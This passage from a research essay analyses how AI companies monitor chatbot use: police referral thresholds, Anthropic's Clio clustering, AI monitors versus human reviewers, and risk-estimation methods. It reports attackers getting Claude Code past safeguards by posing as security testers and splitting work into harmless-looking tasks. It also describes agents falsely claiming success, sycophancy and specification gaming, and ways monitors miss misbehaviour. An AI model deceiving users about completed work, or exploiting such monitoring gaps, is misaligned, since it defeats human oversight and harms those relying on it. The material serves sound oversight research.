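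The formula also leaves out some effects of reporting more people. The police have limited time, so *e* is likely to fall as reports increase. According to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*, a YouTube executive told the Southport Inquiry that British police would be "inundated" if his company reported all the hate speech it removes. The inquiry's barrister was sceptical. Hate speech is also far more common than apparent plans for a shooting, so the executive's point applies less to a company that sends two reports a day than to one that might send hundreds.

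Someone with violent thoughts may also stop mentioning them to ChatGPT if they expect OpenAI to inform the police. OpenAI would then have no warning, and the person would have lost a place to talk. Jenin Younes, a civil rights lawyer quoted by Kitson, argues that mandatory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, warns that biased tools could flag members of minority groups more often. She also notes that therapists who must warn others about a patient have training, a licence and strict legal standards, which AI companies lack.

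OpenAI may still have set the wrong threshold in June 2025. Some of its staff wanted a referral, and the company now says it would make one. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside Europe and the United States already allowed it to share data with authorities to protect the public. The objections apply more strongly to a legal duty to report every frightening conversation than to reporting a case that a dozen employees have debated.

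OpenAI probably already reports many people who would never have attacked anyone. Tech Against Terrorism, a group that studies extremists' use of technology, has counted just over 30 publicly known cases, across eleven AI models, of people using AI in connection with attacks. OpenAI made more than six times as many referrals in one quarter. Unless police are preventing a very large number of attacks without publicizing them, most of the people referred were not about to commit one. By the calculation above, reporting them could still be a sensible policy.

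OpenAI currently sets the threshold, applies it and decides what to publish about the results. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them. Some people have proposed independent bodies that would write the reporting rules and assess threats without exposing users' identities. Such a body could also give companies a second opinion when their own staff disagree.

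OpenAI has promised its first Community Safety Report for early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* and TecnoAndroid. To judge whether the referral threshold is right, outsiders would need to know how many escalated cases OpenAI referred to the police, how many it decided not to refer, and what the police found when they followed up the referrals. OpenAI depends on the police for those findings, so its new contact point in Canada would be more useful if the police also sent information back through it.

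## Clio, the 2025 espionage campaign and patterns across conversations

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. If a hundred accounts each ask for search-engine keywords about the same product, each looks like an ordinary customer. A classifier that scores one exchange at a time would pass every request, and a reviewer who opened any one account would see nothing wrong. In December 2024 Anthropic published a method for finding such patterns, called Clio ("Claude insights and observations"). *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents the method as a way to learn what people do with Claude without having employees read their conversations.

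### How Clio groups conversations

Clio starts with a sample of conversations, possibly a million or more. A language model summarizes each one by answering set questions, such as what task the user wanted done, and is instructed to leave out private details. A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Similar summaries get similar lists, so a request to fix a Python program lies close to a request to fix a Java program and far from a request for a poem.

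Clio then sorts the embeddings into groups with a standard procedure called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*, which can run to many thousands. The software places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Each round reduces the total

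Σ ‖*x* − *c*(*x*)‖²,

where *x* is the embedding of a conversation, *c*(*x*) is the centre of its group, and the sum runs over all conversations.

Next, Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. Claude reads some of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without identifying details. A final automated check removes any descriptions that still contain them. Claude also arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen subjects and work down to thousands of specific ones.

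Each step loses information. In one example from Tamkin and colleagues, taken from a public collection of chats, a player asks why a team in a Roblox game would enter ranked matches while the best teams are online. Clio files the question under competitive gaming strategies, then under gaming and sports business, and finally under media and entertainment.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, or a twentieth of a cent each. Even if each of ChatGPT's 3 billion daily messages counted as a separate conversation, running Clio on all of them would cost about $1.5 million a day, compared with $1.25 billion for human readers.

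### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the test conversations worse.

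The researchers supplied the list of topics for both scores, so the scores measure how well Clio sorts conversations under known headings, which is easier than discovering a subject nobody has listed. Most of the headings Clio generated itself were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading about explaining complex topics and fixing technology problems, where an analyst searching for foreign propaganda might never look.

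People also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests, although they usually kept the most harmful ones.

To test Clio's privacy protections, a model rated text on a scale from one (details that could identify a person) to five (nothing identifying). About 10% of raw conversations identified an individual or a small group such as a company, compared with about 1.5% of the first summaries. None of the final group descriptions narrowed the people involved to a few thousand or fewer. In a separate test on 1,237 examples, the rating model correctly judged whether private details were present 98% of the time.

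The audit covered 5,000 conversations, but analysts see groups of conversations. If each group held 100, as in the paper's cost estimate, the audit checked about 50 groups. By the 3/*n* rule, a clean result from 50 groups is consistent with private details appearing in up to 6% of all groups. A table in the paper gives the sample as 25,000 conversations, which would lower the limit to 1.2%. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper by outside researchers, studies how to extract private information from this kind of output.

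### What happens to a rare conversation

Dropping small groups protects people whose circumstances are unusual. Three conversations about a strike at a particular factory could identify the people involved even without names. But the same rule can hide a rare danger. *CLIOPATRA* gives the example of a minimum of 50 conversations. In a sample of one million, that removes any group that makes up less than one conversation in 20,000, including a weapons project that turns up only once. The minimum number of accounts also removes the conversations of a single person who returns to the same plan every day for a month, whom a human reader would probably remember.

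When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the size limits and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This enforcement version therefore protects users' privacy much less than the research version does. Anthropic restricts it to a small number of employees and excludes some customers, including trusted organisations with zero-data-retention contracts.

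Switching off the size limits would not reliably expose a single dangerous conversation, because k-means puts every conversation into some group. Suppose Clio sorts a million conversations into 5,000 groups of about 200. One conversation about poisoning a relative might land among 199 questions about household chemicals. If Claude reads 50 of the 200 summaries before it describes the group, there is a 25% chance that it reads the dangerous one. Even then, it is instructed to describe what the conversations have in common, so the group's title will probably be about household chemicals. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse" and cannot prove that a kind of behaviour is absent.

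Somebody who reads every conversation can notice a danger that appears in only one, while Clio needs enough similar conversations to form a group. Anthropic can partly make up for this by narrowing the material before grouping it. Before the 2024 US elections, its staff had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, then ran Clio on those alone. A subject that makes up 0.01% of all traffic might make up 5% of such a selection, which is enough to form its own group. But somebody has to think of the selection first, so this works better for an expected danger that may take an unexpected form than for one that nobody expects.

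### Finding coordinated abuse

Clio is much better at finding the same thing done many times. In one case it found a large group of conversations in which different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another group, accounts all used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Clio compares meanings, so it caught several of these attempts that simple software looking for identical text would have missed.

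Staff used Clio's groups only to decide where to look. Designated employees then read flagged conversations and investigated the accounts, and Anthropic says it does not ban anyone solely because of a Clio group. This matters because, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers. A model scored 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, and staff compared the average score in each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the exceptions revealed classifier errors. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do.

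The model also scored conversations that had raised no flag, so the comparison gives some idea of the classifiers' miss rate, assuming the model's scores are correct. Those scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 200 conversations, which is good enough to find groups that deserve a closer look but not to measure a miss rate precisely.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has since used these methods to look for harm that users may not complain about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that might lead someone to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

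The researchers reversed Clio's order by judging each conversation before grouping any. A small Claude model first removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm, then summarised the worrying ones. Software grouped the summaries only after that, so a rare harm could not disappear into a larger group. Severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. The sample contained more than 1,100 such conversations, enough to show what they had in common.

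In one group, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. In another, users asked what to write to a romantic partner and sent Claude's messages almost unchanged. These patterns usually developed over dozens of exchanges. Contractors and safety staff who read only an excerpt could mistake one warm, agreeable reply for ordinary politeness.

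User reports would not have revealed many of these cases either, because people seem to like some of the answers that may harm them, at least at the time. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received more approval than average.

Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a person's, but this is weaker evidence for the ratings than it first looks. On a four-level scale, a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The first filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The study's exact rates are therefore less certain than its findings that these patterns exist and are more common in conversations about relationships than in those about software.

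Anthropic's privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not tell whether someone recovered the next day or came back with a more elaborate belief. A friend would know this, and so would a reviewer who followed one user for a month.

OpenAI's 2026 study of ChatGPT adoption used a classifier to sort messages into a fixed list of categories rather than forming new groups from the conversations. Fixed categories make it easy to compare months, but the classifier has to put a new kind of use in an existing category until someone adds one for it.

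### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, a programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

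The attackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided the operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked harmless on its own.

The group's sustained activity led to its detection. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several a second. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It notified affected organisations and the authorities, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. Afterwards, it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began to develop systems for detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

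The attackers had a problem similar to the oracle operators'. Claude sometimes claimed successes that had not happened, so they had to check its results. This slowed them down, but the false claims were a flaw in the model rather than a safeguard.

Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, how many accounts took part or which tool detected it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic caught the group quickly or whether a tool like Clio was involved. Monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it, since some intrusions succeeded.

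The same way of working has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, describes it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. An attack that would once have needed a skilled team is no longer evidence of one. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse by March 2026. High-risk users now stood out by how they organised the AI's work rather than by their technical skill, and that organisation is hard to see in any one request.

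### How investigators link accounts

OpenAI's investigators use both what people type and what later appears on the internet. The table gives examples from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

| Clue | What investigators found | What it suggested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Script and working hours | Users writing for a supposed Hong Kong consultancy typed the simplified characters of mainland China, mostly during mainland office hours | The users were probably in mainland China |
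| Reused identities | The same invented lawyers worked for several fake law firms | One operation ran the firms |
| Matching text | Six X accounts posted tweets from a batch of seven that one prompt had produced | The accounts had a common supplier |
| A lead from Meta | A ChatGPT user was writing for Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets | The pages belonged to a covert campaign, probably Russian |

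Some people made it easier. Workers in a Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

OpenAI found the largest operation in its report through one account, whose user had links to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had evidently gone ahead without OpenAI's models. Other progress reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Investigators searched for a rare hashtag mentioned in one of the reports and found it on several sites, with cartoons attacking Takaichi that hardly anyone had viewed.

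A method that looks for similar conversations across many accounts would probably have missed this user, because only one account was involved and requests to improve the wording of a report are common. A person who read the report would have seen at once that it was important. OpenAI does not say how it first noticed the account.

Investigators often cannot check what users claim. Messages from the romance scam suggested that it targeted hundreds of people at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. An official writing a progress report for a superior also has a reason to exaggerate.

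It is hard to tell from published cases how many operations go undetected. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month, but these could be most of the networks in operation or a small fraction.

### Readers and linked accounts compared

The operators of an oracle would not have believed GTG-1002's story, because they would have known who was asking and why. A team that puts a hundred questions a day to a system that can only answer them also could not run an attack that needs several actions a second. The main remaining risk would be that the operators themselves wanted to spy on someone.

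Human review of a public service would not bring back those advantages. Suppose a campaign makes 10,000 requests in a day on a service with ChatGPT's traffic, and the company assigns each message at random to one of the 4.2 million readers it would need, each of whom handles 720 exchanges. Only about a dozen readers would receive two of the campaign's requests. Almost everyone else who saw one would see it among 719 unrelated messages, so the campaign would probably go unnoticed even though someone had read every message.

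The company could instead give all of an account's messages to the same reader, who would have a good chance of noticing that a series of security tests never stopped and kept moving to new organisations. But an account that makes two requests a second produces 43,200 in a six-hour shift, enough to occupy 60 readers. Those readers would need to share their findings, and somebody would have to tell them which other accounts belonged to the same group. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account shows that even one returning user can be hard to recognise.

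Software is better than human reviewers at finding patterns across conversations. It can count requests, compare wording and match sign-up details across millions of accounts, and it can detect a pattern without classifying any message as harmful. Deciding which patterns matter is difficult, because a class of students with the same assignment also produces many similar requests, and a real security firm does much of the work that GTG-1002 pretended to do. People still have to examine the accounts and find out who is behind them.

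The person using an account may also not be its owner. Anthropic describes an attacker who stole a customer's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Software that linked those requests to the key's owner would have identified a victim rather than the attacker. Someone at the victim's company might have known at once that nobody there was doing such work, which is an argument for sending some alerts to customers as well as to the provider's staff.

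Neither human reviewers nor software at one company can see what a group does elsewhere. The user identified through Meta's lead had also asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini, and the Chinese progress reports described operators running models on their own computers. OpenAI could see the prompts and Meta could see the pages, so they needed each other's information to connect the two.

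## AI models as transcript readers, compared with people

Clio describes what a group of conversations has in common, so it can miss a single dangerous one. An AI monitor reads one transcript at a time and reports any problems, which is much closer to how a human reviewer works. On narrow questions about a transcript, recent models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. They are much worse at detecting when an agent has not done what it claims, and in one large test several cheap models wrongly flagged at least a third of the harmless examples.

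### How an AI monitor works

The monitor receives a transcript and a set of instructions. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that contains the user's request and the other model's response, with instructions to act as a "rigorous safety auditor" and judge, true or false, whether the response shows misbehaviour. A longer version also requires the type of misbehaviour, its severity and exact quotations as evidence. A human reviewer can check a quoted sentence much faster than a whole transcript.

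A bare true or false gives the company little control over how many transcripts it flags. It gains more control by asking for a confidence as well. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, did this in a study of agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task. The monitor says whether the agent completed the task and gives its confidence *c*, from 0 to 1. Its suspicion score is

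*s* = 1 − *c* if it answers "completed", and *s* = *c* if it answers "not completed".

A monitor that outputs "completed" with 90% confidence therefore produces a score of 0.1. The company can rank its transcripts by score and send reviewers the top 10%, or the top 0.1% if it has fewer staff.

How much of a record the monitor reads at once also affects how closely its scores match people's. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, compared a model that read the whole record of a task with one that examined each step separately. The whole-record scores correlated closely with people's scores (0.85). The step-by-step scores were too high, averaging 0.83 compared with 0.70 from people, presumably because many steps look fine by themselves even when the agent never finishes the task.

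AI models can read transcripts much more cheaply than people can. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) reports 5,757 calls to AI judges for $2.71, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, a monitor could read ChatGPT's 3 billion daily messages for about $1.4 million a day, roughly a thousandth of what human readers would cost. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) also found that every model tested on videos cost far less than human reviewers.

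Agents' transcripts cost more to review because they are longer. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a monitor would read a 200,000-token coding session for 20 cents. A person reading at 240 words a minute would need more than ten hours, which would cost about $520 at $50 an hour. Automated monitoring can still cost the provider a lot in total. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model, says the company monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost".

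### Misses and false alarms

Yang and colleagues' test contains 3,010 examples, half of which show misbehaviour. Each bad response is paired with a harmless response to the same request. Some of the bad responses help with a harmful request or contain insecure code. Others are sycophantic, for example when the model adopts a wrong answer because the user claims to be certain of it. To be sure the user's claim caused the error, the researchers kept only cases where the same model had answered correctly without it. The remaining bad responses show specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. It might write a program that returns the answers a test expects without calculating them.

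The 22 models tested as monitors missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The table gives overall results for four of the models, with the short prompt and with the one that asks for evidence.

| Model | Misses, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
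| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Asking for evidence reduced misses in all four models but raised false alarms in three, despite an instruction in the prompt to be conservative. A model that has to look for incriminating quotations seems to find them in harmless text too.

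These false alarm rates would be too high for a public service. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the short prompt would catch 85 and wrongly flag about 360,000. Ordinary traffic should be easier to classify, because many real users just want a recipe or help with an email, while the harmless examples in the test are responses to the same loaded requests as the harmful ones. The researchers also concentrated on models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, and stronger models have appeared since.

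OpenAI's experience with its own coding agents suggests that a monitor can raise far fewer alerts in practice. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of internal sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. People can easily read that many conversations in five months. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged everything its employees had reported separately, and more. That is weak evidence that the monitor misses little, because employees report only what they notice.

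Monitors also miss some kinds of misbehaviour much more often than others. With the short prompt, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of the safety violations and 33% of the sycophancy. A sycophantic answer may have no single sentence that a monitor can quote, because the fault lies in how the whole answer is slanted to please the user. The contractors in Project Lily look for sycophancy, so paying people to read a sample of replies may be worthwhile even if software reads all of them.

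Yang and colleagues tried to improve a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with extra training. Before this training, it missed 59% of the insecure programs in the test and 49% of the specification gaming in code. After training on insecure code, it missed none of the insecure programs, with 3% false alarms, but missed 86% of the gaming. Training on all 153,581 of their examples left it missing 70% of the gaming. A larger version of the model showed the same pattern. The main attraction of an AI monitor over a classifier is that it might report a problem nobody has listed, and training it on known problems can weaken that ability.

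### Agents that wrongly claim success

An airline's agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686 to their card, but the airline's database has no record of a refund. Advani calls this a false success and found 616 examples among 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The customer leaves satisfied and doesn't complain until the money fails to arrive.

Advani tested how well five models could pick out these cases under several prompts. The models were scored by AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's last message. A small detector that used counts of words and word pairs, and was trained on labelled examples, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in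 training. It took about a millisecond per transcript, while a call to a language model took about four seconds.

Advani reports that if reviewers can read 10% of the transcripts, they find 13% of the false successes using the best AI judge and 72% using the detector. Half of the detector's flags are correct. The 13% and 72% figures exaggerate the difference between the two methods because they come from different sets of transcripts. The reported precision and recall imply that about 45% of the transcripts in the judge's set were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of them by flagging one transcript in ten. Only about 7% of the transcripts in the detector's set were false successes, so the detector could in principle have found them all.

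The AUROC scores allow a fairer comparison. If each reader's suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width for real and false successes, and 7% of transcripts are false successes, then a reader that flags 10% of transcripts would find about 20% of the false successes with an AUROC of 0.64 and about 45% with an AUROC of 0.83. The detector is still better, but by a factor of about two instead of more than five.

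The judges did badly because they relied on the agent's confident closing message. Three of them rated transcripts with phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than transcripts in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had actually happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 0.63 when it saw the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

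This bias is worse than random error. An agent that reports it could not process a refund gets a worse score than one that falsely reports it did. A company that used such scores to train its agents would reward them for hiding failures.

Advani also tested the judges and the detector on coding agents that operate personal apps. The judges scored at most 0.54, and the detector scored 0.95. These scores are weaker evidence against the judges than they appear, because Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task but scored them on telling false claims apart from admitted failures. The agent had failed in both cases, so a judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time would have scored 0.5.

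The detector did worse in a field it had not been trained on. It scored about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. A simpler version recovered to about 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field. Advani also identified false successes partly by their wording, which could favour a detector that counts words. However, the detector did almost as well when it learned from transcripts without their closing messages.

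These results all concern AI agents, whose claims Advani could compare with a database. An ordinary chat about a divorce has no such record, so they are weak evidence of how well a monitor would judge one. The AI judges also date from 2024 and 2025. Advani didn't ask people to do the judges' task, and a tired reviewer might believe a confident closing message too.

Checking the database would work better than reading more carefully. In the airline and retail simulations, only the agent could change the records, and false successes made up 45% and 48% of its failures. In the telecom simulation, the customer could check the result independently, and false successes made up 3%. Advani warns that one such setting is not enough to prove that the checking caused the difference.

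### How often people miss rare cases

Full human review guarantees that somebody reads every exchange, but readers can still miss things. Psychologists have studied this mostly with visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

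Training does not remove people's tendency to miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials had a target, and attributes the misses at low prevalence mainly to wandering attention.

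People also get worse at spotting rare targets during long shifts. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people monitoring for rare targets missed 40% of them in the first two minutes and 76% by the end, though the 76% is imprecise because each block had only two rare targets. People who saw frequent targets improved, and were missing about 17% by the end. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* notes that vigilance typically declines within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the drop in the first 15, whereas the readers in the ChatGPT calculation would work for six hours.

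Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026, *Advances in vigilance research*). *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes evidence that people often can still see the target but demand more certainty before they respond. If that is true of transcript readers, a manager could help by encouraging them to report doubtful cases. Shorter shifts would help more if the readers have stopped paying attention.

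Harmful exchanges may be far rarer than the targets in these experiments. Each reader in the ChatGPT calculation reads 720 exchanges a day. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the reader would see one about every 14 working days. If one in a million is harmful, the reader would see one about every six years, and would have good reason to stop expecting any.

Suppose readers missed 30% of harmful exchanges, the miss rate in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment. On the day with 100 harmful exchanges, a staff that read all million exchanges would miss 30 of the harmful ones, three times as many as the hypothetical classifier in the first section. But reading differs from searching an image, and the true miss rate could be much lower for blatant requests, such as a plain request for help with a poisoning, and higher for subtle ones. The experiments still show that a company should measure its readers' misses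 before treating human review as the standard.

Flags help reviewers partly by making harmful cases more common in what they read. If half the flagged transcripts are harmful, reviewers work under the conditions in which people miss the smallest share of harmful cases. If fewer than 1% are, as with the imaginary classifier, they work under the conditions that produced the 30% miss rate. Reducing false alarms can therefore improve reviewers' accuracy as well as reduce their workload.

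Other remedies have a poor record. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including having two people search together. Only one, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did no better than having two people read each scan. A company could still plant harmful transcripts to measure how many its reviewers miss, but it should not expect this to keep them alert.

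### People and models on the same transcripts

The fairest comparison gives people and models the same items and has someone else decide the right answers. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) did this with 522 customer-support cases. Human annotators and a judge based on GPT-4o checked whether a summary covered the customer's problem, recorded what the company's agent had promised and was true to the conversation. The researchers scored both against an expert's labels. Although they combined three human passes by majority vote, the AI judge did better than the annotators on almost every measure. It also worked about 15 times faster.

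Other studies have no expert to settle the answer, so they measure how often readers agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two readers who flag almost nothing will agree on almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two readers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

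In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour by AI systems, six people and an AI judge labelled the same 90 items, with each person labelling 30. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), less often than people agreed with each other (88.9%, κ = 0.76). In *MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, an AI judge agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other (82.6% against 79.3%). The people could see the judge's written evidence before they decided, which may have influenced them towards its verdict.

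Two careful people therefore disagree about one item in nine, or one in five, even with a rubric, so no monitor can agree with all its reviewers. These studies also contain many examples of the behaviour they test for, so they don't show how well people or models would detect one bad transcript in 10,000.

Models have more trouble when the question covers a whole session. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three AI judges with three people on 200 records of coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with people on concrete checks, such as whether an agent had damaged its working environment. They struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking all its actions across a long log. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* describes a simpler mistake, in which a judge counted one agent's error against the agent that reported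 it.

A company can give people the cases in which the monitor is most likely to be wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) studies when a content-moderation model should do this. If *e* is the chance that the monitor's verdict is wrong, and a reviewer would correct it, then review is worth paying for when

*e* × cost of a mistake > cost of a review.

A five-minute review at $50 an hour costs about $4. If a mistake costs $1,000, human review is worth paying for when the chance of error is above 0.4%. The study considers reviews that cost between 0.4 and 0.9 times as much as a mistake, which might be realistic for a misfiled advertisement but not for a missed poisoning. The rule also depends on a trustworthy estimate of the chance of error, and the confidence scores from Advani's judges barely separated false successes from real ones.

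### Correcting a monitor with a few human labels

People can check a monitor by labelling a small random sample themselves. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine such labels with AI labels for a much larger number of items. For a simple yes-or-no fault, their estimate of how common it is comes to

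estimate = η*A* + (*H* − η*a*).

*A* is the share of the large set that the AI labels as faulty. *H* is the share of the small sample that people label as faulty, and *a* is the share of that sample that the AI labels as faulty. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the AI. At η = 0, it uses only the human labels.

Suppose an AI monitor reads a million answers and flags 5% of them as sycophantic. People read 1,000 other answers from the same traffic and find 30 sycophantic ones, or 3%. The monitor flags 48 of those 1,000, including 25 of the 30. With the monitor's flag rates weighted by η = 0.5, the estimated sycophancy rate is 2.5% + (3% − 2.4%) = 3.1%.

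The AI's errors cancel out on average because *A* and *a* come from the same traffic, so the estimate is unbiased even if the monitor is bad. A good monitor makes the estimate more precise. In this example, the standard error, a measure of random variation, falls from 0.54 percentage points with human labels alone to about 0.41. People would have to label about 1,700 answers to match that precision without the AI. Zhang and colleagues set η from earlier data, so a monitor whose labels correlate only weakly with people's labels gets little weight.

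Their method then raises an alarm if the deployed model has become worse. It keeps a running average of the model's error rate and calculates a lower bound *L* for it. It also calculates an upper bound *U* for the error rate before deployment. The alarm goes off when

*L* > *U* + ε,

where ε is the deterioration the company will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit chosen in advance, however long the monitoring runs and however poor the AI's labels are. They used a limit of 25% in most tests, which a company might find too high. The proof does not limit how late an alarm can come.

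In the main test with a language model, a small Qwen model answered questions from standard exams and quizzes. At each step, the system received one question with a true answer and 15 with answers supplied by another model. The questions became harder from step 200, and the running error rate passed the limit at step 280. The system raised the alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 when it used only the true answers. When GPT-4.1 supplied the other answers, it raised the alarm at about step 450.

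The gain is modest, and the test measured exam accuracy rather than misuse. The running average also reacts slowly, because a fault that appears after a year of good service is averaged with the whole year's results.

The correction fails when harms are rare, as do random checks of an oracle's answers. If the sample contains no harmful exchange, people find nothing and the monitor probably flags nothing, so the estimate is just the monitor's own figure multiplied by η. A company could have people label more of the transcripts that scored just below the flagging threshold, then weight the results to account for the uneven selection. This would find harms that the monitor narrowly missed, but few of those it scored as completely innocent.

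The method also treats human labels as correct. If reviewers enjoy flattery as much as users do, they will label flattering answers as fine, and the company will conclude that they are.

### Errors that the monitor and the model share

A second human reviewer catches some of the first one's mistakes because two tired people often miss different things, while copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistake. If the monitor is also related to the model it checks, it may accept an answer for the same bad reason that led the model to produce it.

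Advani's study contains a similar case. The agent with the highest rate of false success was Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it acts. It often reasoned that the requested action should have worked, then announced success without checking. The AI judges took such announcements as evidence. The agents and judges came from several companies, so using another company's model as the judge is not enough to avoid a shared weakness.

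A second monitor helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's. If two monitors each miss 15% of misbehaviour independently, and either can raise a flag, together they miss about 2%. But if each also wrongly flags 36% of harmless transcripts, again independently, together they flag 59% of them. A company should therefore test candidate monitors on the same human-labelled transcripts and compare their mistakes, since a slightly weaker model that makes different mistakes may be the better second monitor.

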